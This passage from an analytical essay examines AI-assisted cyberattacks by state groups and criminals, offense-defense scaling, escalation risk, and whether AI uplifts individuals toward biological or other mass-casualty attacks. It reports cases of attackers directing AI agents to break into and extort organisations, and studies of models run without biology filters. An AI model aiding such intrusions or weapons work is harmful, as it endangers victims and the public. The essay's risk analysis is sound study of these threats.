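CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. It also said that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). The success rate could therefore be anywhere from under 5% to about 70%, depending on the standard of proof.

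The increase in speed is clearer. Over the previous 15 years, CrowdStrike had typically seen human intruders enter up to 40 commands an hour, but with Artex it saw more than 1,500. Many of an agent's commands lead nowhere, so successful break-ins must have increased by less than the command rate. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, in a single intrusion. At an illustrative price of 30 cents per million tokens, that would cost $420, which a gang could also afford.

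The human operator still chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important moments. The operator also gave the agents access keys to use against a Greek government body. Some came from a copy of the mail server's directory made in 2022, and the organisation had probably never changed them. Another reportedly came from an email leak in 2024. Criminals trade leaked passwords too, but an intelligence service has better reason to keep material on a foreign ministry for four years, and the same AI is more useful to an attacker who has such an archive.

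CrowdStrike's evidence is stronger than Anthropic's, because the attackers sometimes left their control computer exposed and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work. Still, CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that no government or victim had confirmed the findings.

CrowdStrike concluded that Artex let a small team pursue more targets without changing the group's basic mission. Microsoft reported something similar about Storm-0940, another group it links to the Chinese state. That group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, a software company, and sometimes gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing an organisation.

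### Extortion and theft

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data, rather than locking the victims' files, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the ransom notes. According to Anthropic, people directed these break-ins much more closely than they did the Chinese campaign a few months later.

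If each of the 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. That is far less than the damage from NotPetya, but it is a large sum for one person. Stolen hospital records can also cause harm that is not counted in a ransom demand.

Criminals probably use Artex too. In November the FBI described financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which thieves used Artex to take personal information on about 67,000 people. The alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), also warned that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes the attacker as unknown. The attacker may have been working for a state, as the Binance thieves probably were.

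Not every automated campaign does well. One Chinese-speaking attacker aimed an AI agent at 460 targets and got login data from three systems, according to IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026). The success rate was under 1%, but an attacker loses little when an attempt fails, and three break-ins may be enough for a thief.

By September 2026 Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using the methods of the 2025 Chinese campaign. If the Chinese group was the first to work this way, its lead lasted about a year at most. Removing Artex from the software site GitHub did little to stop its spread. It was no longer available there after 8 October, but by 24 November researchers had counted 8,427 Artex control pages on the open internet, 7,596 of which had appeared after the removal. Some of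 those pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

### Attacks without a culprit

In late November Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two of the three aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water and telephone services. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports no major disruption. The Swiss authorities did not blame anyone or name the victims.

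The high success rate may be misleading, because the victims came forward voluntarily. A company that repels an attack has less reason to report it and may not notice that AI was involved. The attackers' aims are unknown, so the cases could be spying, preparation for extortion or something else. They are evidence that AI agents can get into important companies, but we can't tell from them whether states or criminals use such agents more.

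The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describes campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. The bureau uses "Super Intelligence" as a label for AI, not to claim that the attackers have a system far beyond human ability. The warning names no attackers or victims and gives no number of attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in the United States, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

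### How the cases compare

| Case | Attacker | Aim | Automation | Targets | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | Sabotage | Spread by itself, without AI | Ukraine, then companies in dozens of countries | About $10 billion |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal gang | Extortion | No AI agents | One company | Pipeline shut for about five days; $4.4 million ransom |
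| Extortion with Claude, 2025 | One criminal | Extortion | AI did much of the work under close direction | At least 17 organisations | Stolen data; some demands above $500,000 |
| Spying with Claude, 2025 | Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | Spying | AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work | About 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins |
| South Korean data theft, 2026 | Unknown | Money | AI agents | Financial institutions | Data on about 67,000 people |
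| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Chinese state group, according to CrowdStrike | Spying | AI agents; a person chose targets and stepped in at times | More than 200 organisations | 9 confirmed break-ins, perhaps 140 |
| Swiss attacks, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | AI agents | Five organisations | Four break-ins; no major disruption |
| FBI warning, 2026 | Not named | Data theft and possibly other aims | Largely automated; people still in charge | Several critical sectors worldwide | No figures |

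The state campaigns that used AI agents were all for spying, and none did visible damage close to NotPetya's. So the evidence supports a narrow version of the premise, that AI lets states spy on many more targets with the same staff. There is still no proof that AI has made cyberwarfare more damaging.

A defender of the premise can reply that it is too early to judge by damage. Spying does harm that can't be measured in money, such as the loss of a foreign ministry's negotiating position. States may also be saving prepared sabotage for a war, and Russia has kept attempting attacks. Constantin reports that Britain and the EU blamed a centre of Russia's FSB for a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid that could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. Polish investigators suspected that a language model had helped write one of the destructive programs. But the attack caused no blackout,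 programs that wipe files are fairly simple to write without AI, and the attackers of French refrigerators needed only default passwords.

States seem to be the main danger to power and water, while criminals probably cause most of the harm to ordinary companies because there are so many of them. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that about 75% of them appeared to involve states. In the technology industry, CrowdStrike attributed 65% of the intrusions that people carried out by hand to attackers who wanted money. AI agents had not clearly changed either pattern by December 2026.

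### How attack and defence scale

AI finds weaknesses for defenders as well as attackers. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more in searching for software flaws, the attacker can benefit at first and the defender later. They compared this to a land invasion. If both armies are small, the defender cannot guard the whole border, and extra soldiers on each side at first help the attacker break through at an unguarded point. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can guard every point, and further growth helps the defender.

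Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker gets in by finding one that the defender has not fixed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance if the defender installs every fix | Attacker's chance if the defender installs 80% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
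| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

In the middle column, better searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In the last column, the defender gains very little even when both sides find almost everything, because one flaw in five stays open. The long-run advantage for defence therefore depends on people installing the fixes. A published fix can also help an attacker work out what the flaw was, as Lee's experiment with Firefox showed.

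The time taken to repair flaws also matters, because the number of known flaws open at any moment is roughly the number found each day multiplied by the days it takes to close one. If AI finds 30 flaws a day in an organisation's software and each repair takes 30 days, about 900 are open at any time. Cutting the repair time to three days would reduce that to 90. If AI found ten times as many flaws and repairs still took 30 days, 9,000 would be open, although most might be of little use to an attacker.

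### The British defenders' view

The NCSC's review of the year to August 2026 is close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's position. The agency thinks a "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. But it warns that this advantage "is not a given" and requires investment (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

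The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks that year and classed 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and flaws the victim could already have fixed. State hackers often used these methods too. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

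AI has already increased the number of software flaws being fixed. The developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in its core in one month. In a pilot project called DROMOS, the British government used AI to search its own networks and found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws, but by the end of the month the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had temporarily knocked out online services.

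These two observations fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where more searching helps the attacker. Attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while a hospital has to test every fix before installing it on machines that patients depend on. The advantage may later move to defenders, but nobody knows when.

AI will help some defenders sooner than others. Banks and defence ministries can pay for constant AI testing and fast repairs, while small firms and local councils often run old equipment that no longer gets security updates. If that gap grows, spies and saboteurs will find their most valuable targets harder to reach, but criminals will still have plenty of easy victims. State hacking could then cause a smaller share of the total damage, even if governments have the best AI. Britain is trying to narrow the gap with Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents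 to protect organisations across the country, and has set aside £60 million for its first phase.

The NCSC's forecasts cover both criminals and states. The agency thinks it highly likely that by 2028 somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure, and that China and Russia will routinely use AI in their hacking. It names China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure and thinks China probably intends to. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which does its own hacking abroad, but its review covers threats to Britain and does not assess what Britain or its allies do with the same tools.

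### Why hacking has rarely led to war

Hacking by states could do far more harm than any of these cases if it started an armed conflict, but so far it has hardly ever done so. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states and found 110 cyber incidents, which involved only 20 of the pairs. Most of the incidents did little damage, and states responded with restraint.

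NotPetya tested that restraint most severely. It damaged companies in NATO countries, and the victims' governments responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges. Neither NotPetya nor the attempt on Poland's grid led to an armed response. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, President Joe Biden said that the Russian government did not appear to be involved, and pressed Moscow to act against gangs on its territory.

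The best-known uses of force against hackers came in existing conflicts with groups that could not retaliate as a powerful state could. An American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for Islamic State, in Syria in 2015. In 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using.

For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks that did the same damage by different means. People were less willing to support a forceful response when the attack came through computers. Kreps and Schneider compare this reluctance to a firebreak, the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading. Answers about hypothetical attacks may not predict how people would react to real deaths, but the governments that NotPetya harmed behaved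 much as the survey suggests.

Researchers give practical reasons for the restraint. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that a useful break-in takes a long time to prepare and often has limited or uncertain effects, so a government can't easily answer one attack with a bigger one. Secrecy also lets leaders ignore an attack without looking weak. Hacking can also replace force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States disrupted Iranian military computers instead.

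### Speed, scale and automatic replies

AI weakens some of these reasons more than others. It cuts preparation time, as Storm-0940's three-hour break-ins show, so a government may soon be able to answer one cyberattack with another on the same day. But Storm-0940 was breaking into cloud accounts. Deliberately causing a blackout requires detailed knowledge of particular equipment, and there is no public case of an AI agent causing one within hours.

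The historical record is less reassuring if the number of incidents grows. Suppose each serious incident between rivals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war. With 110 incidents, the chance of at least one war is about 10%, so the peaceful record of 2001–11 would be unsurprising. With 1,100 incidents, it rises to about 67%. This calculation assumes that all incidents are equally dangerous, but most of the break-ins that AI has added so far are for spying, which governments have long tolerated from one another.

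Automatic responses are dangerous only if they reach beyond the defender's own network. The FBI advises organisations to let software immediately cancel stolen passwords and cut off infected machines, and to have people review the decisions afterwards. The first phase of Cyber Shield will also detect and block attacks. If such a system makes a mistake, the defender temporarily loses some of its own services, and no foreign government has reason to retaliate.

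A system that struck back automatically could hit innocent parties, because hackers usually work through computers they have taken over from others. If it identified the true attacker 95% of the time and replied to 20 attacks a year, it would hit about one innocent party a year, perhaps a hospital or a neutral country's ministry. At 2,000 attacks a year, it would hit about 100. AI increases both the number of attacks and the temptation to automate the reply, since people cannot keep up with 1,500 commands an hour. Governments can avoid this danger fairly easily by letting software block attacks while people decide whether to counterattack.

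States have less control over how a rival interprets their spying. The political scientist Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state which finds an intruder in an important network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is collecting information or preparing an attack. This is another form of the security dilemma. In peacetime the victim can investigate for weeks, but a government that found foreign AI agents in its military communications during a crisis between nuclear powers might have only hours. Agents that make as many mistakes as Claude did in 2025 could also disable a system that their operators only wanted to spy on. Criminals have little reason to break into such networks, so this risk comes mainly from states, and it grows with every sensitive network their agents enter.

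## Mass killing and wars started by individuals or rogue groups

Premise 6 is that non-state actors with the same AI would do less harm than states. It is weakest for attacks where one success could kill a great many people or start a war, unlike criminal hacking, which mostly costs money. Until now, mostly governments have had the means to kill on that scale or start a war.

### Motive and ability

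Long before modern AI existed, Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that new technologies would bring "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within reach of individuals. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and secret information, but genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology might require only knowledge. Unlike bombs, their products could also copy themselves. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people in 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's with a mail bomb. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist.

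Amodei developed this into an argument that AI could give people who want to commit mass murder the ability to do it. A person who could create a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined character. Such people have a lot to lose, so they may be even less likely than others to want to kill on that scale. A lonely and enraged person may want to but lacks the skill. An AI model could guide that person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer.

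One exception to the pattern is Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. Amodei also takes seriously the possibility that hardly anyone would use the new ability. A germ might infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most disturbed loners may also lack the patience for months of work. Amodei thinks relying on this would be reckless, because some terrorists do plan for years, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years.

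The point about patience is stronger than Amodei allows, at least for now. A person too impulsive to finish a degree could also be too impulsive to finish a long project with an AI tutor. Impulsiveness would protect the public much less if AI agents and laboratory robots did most of the work.

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon writes that if AI let people everywhere design and release deadly, infectious germs, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Fearon adds that governments have a reason to hold back besides deterrence, because a germ could also sicken their own population. Fearon also notes that producing and spreading a weapon on an industrial scale is much harder than designing one, and easier for the authorities to notice. These obstacles matter least for a germ that spreads by itself.

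Fearon also fears subversion. He expects small groups to use AI to spread distrust until societies can no longer act together, even against shared dangers. The evidence for this is weaker. Propaganda experiments have mostly measured whether people change their opinions, and they found small effects in ordinary use. Those experiments don't refute Fearon, because he expects people to become more suspicious and divided rather than to change their opinions. But he also says that social media already has this effect without much help from AI, which makes it hard to know how much AI would add.

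### Easy nukes and safe first strikes

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the danger from individuals with a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, because of delusions or just to see what would happen. Bostrom uses the term "the apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. None of them could destroy civilisation alone, but several hundred people could each destroy a city.

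The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five fairly skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. If such a team could instead make a germ able to kill billions, civilisation would probably collapse within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

In the "safe first strike" scenario, only advanced states have nuclear weapons, but technology has made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side attacks first destroys the other's weapons and escapes serious retaliation, so an ordinary government may attack only because it fears that its rival is about to. In the "easy nukes" scenario, by contrast, a few people could destroy cities even if almost everyone else were peaceful.

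Bostrom points out that if only one in a million actors with nuclear weapons would strike first, a handful of nuclear states would be little cause for alarm. At the same rate, 50 million people with easy access to nuclear weapons would include about 50 attackers. Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming first strike possible, so he has good reason to worry more about individuals than about states.

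Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure that no such invention will ever exist. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post named after Bostrom's paper, that people often say small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, but that he had yet to see a series of data showing such a trend. He also warned against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. That warning has some force because Bostrom thinks that stopping easy nukes would take constant surveillance of everybody, which would give governments the power over their citizens that Amodei fears most.

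### Many people with a tiny chance each

Many individuals can together pose a greater risk than a few states, even if each individual is far less likely to attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten states each have a 0.5% chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills at least a million people. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. If 100,000 people are capable of such an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying one out, the chance is 9.5%. That is about twice the risk from the states, although each state is 5,000 times as likely to attack as each person.

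The ranking depends on how many people have the ability and on how deadly the attacks are.

| Capable people | Yearly chance of at least one attack by them | How deadly a state's attack must be, compared with theirs, for equal expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | One-fiftieth as deadly |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | Equally deadly |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | Twice as deadly |
| 1 million | 63% | 20 times as deadly |
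| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 200 times as deadly |

If an attack by one of the ten states would kill 100 million people and an attack by an individual would kill 1 million, the states remain the greater danger until about 5 million people are able to carry out such an attack. But an individual who released a contagious germ might also kill 100 million, and then 50,000 people able to do so would be as dangerous as the ten states.

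AI could enable more people to carry out a mass killing, and these people could be more willing to do so than those who are able to today. Suppose 100,000 experts have the ability now, each is a tenth as likely to attack as an ordinary person, and the chance that at least one of them attacks is about 1% a year. Giving the same ability to 900,000 ordinary people would raise the yearly chance of an attack to about 60%.

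However, most attempts would probably fail. If one in 20 succeeded, the original 100,000 people would have only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and it would take a million such people to match the risk from states.

The figure for states is probably too high for nuclear war in the past. If ten states had each had a 0.5% yearly chance of starting a nuclear war since 1945, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would have been about 2%. Nobody can check the figure for individuals this way, because so few people have had the ability. If the true chance is one in ten million, the 100,000 people are much less dangerous than the states. The calculation also treats people as independent, although one successful attack could inspire others.

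### What Aum Shinrikyo managed

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most groups to having the motive and the means for mass killing. It tried for several years to make biological weapons. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill with anthrax.

The sect had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994, nine months before its attack on the Tokyo subway. It rushed to prepare the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and the poor quality of the sarin limited the deaths.

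For a study published in 2011, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the sect and concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to such groups than biological ones. They emphasised hands-on skill, which people learn more by practice than by reading. They also found that the sect's strict hierarchy provided money for the weapons programmes but distorted members' judgement of them.

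An AI adviser would have helped the group more with spotting scientific mistakes than with manual skills, and a leader who ignores bad news from followers might also ignore it from a machine. How much AI would help the next such group therefore depends partly on whether it can replace laboratory experience.

### Novices in the laboratory

The best public experiment on this question found little benefit from the AI models of mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

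Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI came to see AI as less useful over the weeks.

The trial had so few successes that it could also have missed a real benefit. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes for a statistically significant advantage. It did get further on most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success. Amodei says that Anthropic's own measurements in mid-2025 suggested a doubling or tripling in several relevant areas.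 Only the doubling falls within the trial's range.

AI helps much more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Together, the two studies suggest that by 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill.

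Models have improved since then. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not as having reached its higher threshold for new ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached a similar conclusion, saying the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon.

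These reports are a good reason not to treat the 2025 trial as reassurance about current models, but they are a developer's judgements and do not show that novices can now finish the work in a real laboratory. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, noted that the evidence on new weapons depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. Companies may struggle to repeat such tests for every new model.

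A "well-resourced" actor, with laboratories and trained staff, can also make fuller use of good advice than a loner can. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and adds that advanced AI could speed up these programmes. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the version of the model for the general public, with almost all biology questions blocked. Such blocks are less of an obstacle to a government that can train its own model than to a loner.

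So the biological evidence does not yet overturn premise 6, but it shows that lack of knowledge is quickly becoming less of a barrier. If the remaining barriers failed even once, the resulting harm could outweigh a great deal of ordinary harm by states.

### Cartel drones and plots with chatbots

Small groups can quickly adopt a new weapon when it is cheap and easy to use. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels.

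| Period | Cartel drone attacks in Mexico |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

At the 2023 rate, the cartels would have carried out about 520 attacks in a year, more than 100 times as many as in 2020. The figures end in 2023, so they don't show the effect of more recent AI. They also count attacks, not deaths, so they don't provide the evidence Hanson requested that small groups can do ever more harm.

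The cartels achieved this growth with ordinary drones and human pilots. People with links to cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone warfare, but the reports came after most of the growth. Kempkey and colleagues stress that so far human skill has spread, rather than knowledge of AI. Brookings' *Cascading chaos* reported that by 2022 researchers had identified 440 cases of non-state actors using drones, and predicted that AI would make such attacks more efficient and deadly.

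In a war zone, groups can learn skills that they can't learn from a chatbot, such as how to get a drone past jamming. States sometimes provide this expertise directly. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, although the same reports say this help had only a modest effect. Some of the capabilities of non-state groups are therefore a by-product of wars between states.

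Terrorists have also begun to use chatbots. Kempkey and colleagues mention several attacks in 2025 whose planners used AI, including a truck attack in New Orleans and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, but found little evidence that AI made the attacks more effective than older methods would have. This is what we would expect if most terrorists struggle more to get materials, keep their nerve and avoid detection than to find information.

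### The Pahalgam attack

A rogue group can cause a catastrophe by provoking states that have highly destructive weapons, even if it has none itself. In June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third party sets off.

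On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians, nearly all of them Indian tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. A little-known group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India described the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant organisation based in Pakistan, and accused Pakistan of supporting the attackers. Pakistan denied involvement and proposed a neutral investigation.

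On 7 May India attacked what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Over four days the two countries, which both have nuclear weapons, fought with aircraft, drones, artillery and missiles, and hit each other's air bases. Dozens of people died, many of them civilians, before a ceasefire on 10 May.

The attackers used guns, and there is no public evidence that AI affected the massacre. The case matters because such a small attack could have caused so much harm. If the fighting had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a nuclear war that killed 20 million people, its expected death toll was 20,000, nearly 800 times the number killed at Pahalgam.

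It is hard to say whether the risk of war between India and Pakistan came from the gunmen or from the governments. Lashkar-e-Taiba's gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, and India did not respond with military force. In 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan. India's response to an attack in 2025 was much larger still, although that attack killed fewer people than either of the earlier ones. The danger therefore depended more on how governments chose to respond than on how many people the terrorists killed.

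After the ceasefire, Indian officials said India would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. The threat may persuade Pakistan to restrain militants on its territory, but it also makes it simpler for a group that wants a war to start one.

AI could increase the danger that an attack by a rogue group leads to nuclear war. The group could use AI to plan the attack or to fake evidence that a foreign government had ordered it. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fabricated video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Governments could use AI to pick targets faster, which would leave less time to find out who was responsible for the attack. If AI doubled the number of such attacks and also doubled the chance that each one leads to nuclear war, the risk would be four times as high. Taking AI away from either rogue groups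 or governments would then halve the risk.

The attack is also hard to classify because the public evidence does not show whether Pakistani officials chose the target, only tolerated the group or had no part in it. India went to war without waiting for proof that would have convinced outsiders.

### How small wars could grow

Kempkey and colleagues count the conflict between India and Pakistan among those that could draw in great powers, along with the conflicts in the South China Sea and Sudan. They say the two countries have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, with the United States closer to India and China closer to Pakistan. This overlooks the 1971 war, when the Soviet Union supported India and the United States sent an aircraft carrier group towards the Bay of Bengal in support of Pakistan. When India and Pakistan fought in 2025, the United States acted more as a mediator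 than as India's patron, though India disputes how much the mediation mattered.

None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high and that skill, and sometimes luck, kept it under control. They cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally. In about 41% of them, the promise failed to prevent an attack or escalation. American warning systems also produced nearly three moderately serious false alarms a week between 1977 and 1984.

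No proxy war has led to a superpower war, but that doesn't show that the risk was negligible. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 7% chance of leading to one, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. A risk of 1% or 2% per war would easily fit the record. Proxies can also reduce the danger by letting a great power pursue limited aims without fighting openly. Russia relied largely on proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its relations with NATO became far more dangerous after it invaded openly in 2022.

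Kempkey and colleagues judge that smaller conflicts are likely to make a great-power war more probable as AI advances, though perhaps only slightly. They consider the evidence on terrorism weaker, but still judge that smaller conflicts will probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic attacks. Nine in ten terrorist attacks already take place in countries with an armed conflict, where groups gain the practical experience that a chatbot lacks. They think it highly likely that skills and AI from war zones will raise the success rate of attempted catastrophic attacks, but call an increase in the severity of attacks only "a realistic possibility".

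The study leaves out much of what a comparison would need. It does not estimate the size of these effects or the risk of wars that great powers start directly. It also does not model how the effects combine, so its reasoning could count the spread of AI twice or miss two dangers reinforcing each other. All its judgements assume that smaller states and armed groups will get highly capable AI.

Their category of smaller conflicts is much wider than violence by rogue groups. It also includes wars between smaller states and proxy wars waged by great powers, so much of the danger they describe comes from governments. A war between India and Pakistan counts as a smaller conflict, even if a few gunmen only trigger it and both governments use AI to fight it.

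## Whether keeping AI from rogue groups worsens rivalry between states

The simplest way to keep a dangerous AI model from a violent sect like Aum Shinrikyo is to let very few people have it. But if only a handful of governments and companies have the model, other countries might fear for their safety. Publishing it would ease that fear but would also make it available to the sect. How much keeping AI from rogue groups conflicts with reassuring other countries depends on whether a government restricts chips, model files or permission to use a model.

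### Four arrangements

The table compares four ways of holding a model that could help with both hacking and biological weapons. Nobody has yet tried a government-run or shared project with such a model, so the entries for those two are guesses.

| Arrangement | Arms racing | Propaganda | Hacking | Mass-casualty attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run project | Worst, especially if secret | Few outsiders could expose misuse at home | State units gain; gangs have to wait | Little help for loners; a state weapons programme could gain |
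| Private firms under regulation | Moderate, since other countries can buy some access | Firms can ban propagandists, but could slant their own chatbots | Firms can watch their customers | Little help for loners while safeguards hold |
| Open-weight release | Less fear of a monopoly | Anyone can run a campaign without a supplier watching | Gangs and poorer states gain most; defenders also gain | Worst, since nobody can recall the files |
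| Project shared by several states | Lowest among members; outsiders may race | Members could check one another | Depends on whether members may use the model for spying | Little help for loners if the files stay secure |

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A government can protect model files with guards and security clearances, so a gang would struggle to steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such a project because it would provoke rivals, and they point out that satellites could easily spot the site. The project could also lose many of its best people, because at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

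Amodei would leave development with private firms and begin with laws that make them disclose their safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test the firms' safeguards as well, partly because much knowledge about weapons is classified. They prefer legal liability to licences, since good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. The main objection is that firms also race one another and may neglect safety to win.

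Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), partly because it would stop a few companies from holding all the power. But open release would only partly calm rival states, because a country with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies of a free model, and its rivals would still have reason to fear it. Open release would also give the model to rogue groups, which may need only one copy to do harm.

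Rivalry between states can cause AI models to spread. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI. A country that is behind in AI has good reason to give models away, because doing so can earn goodwill abroad and take customers from the leader.

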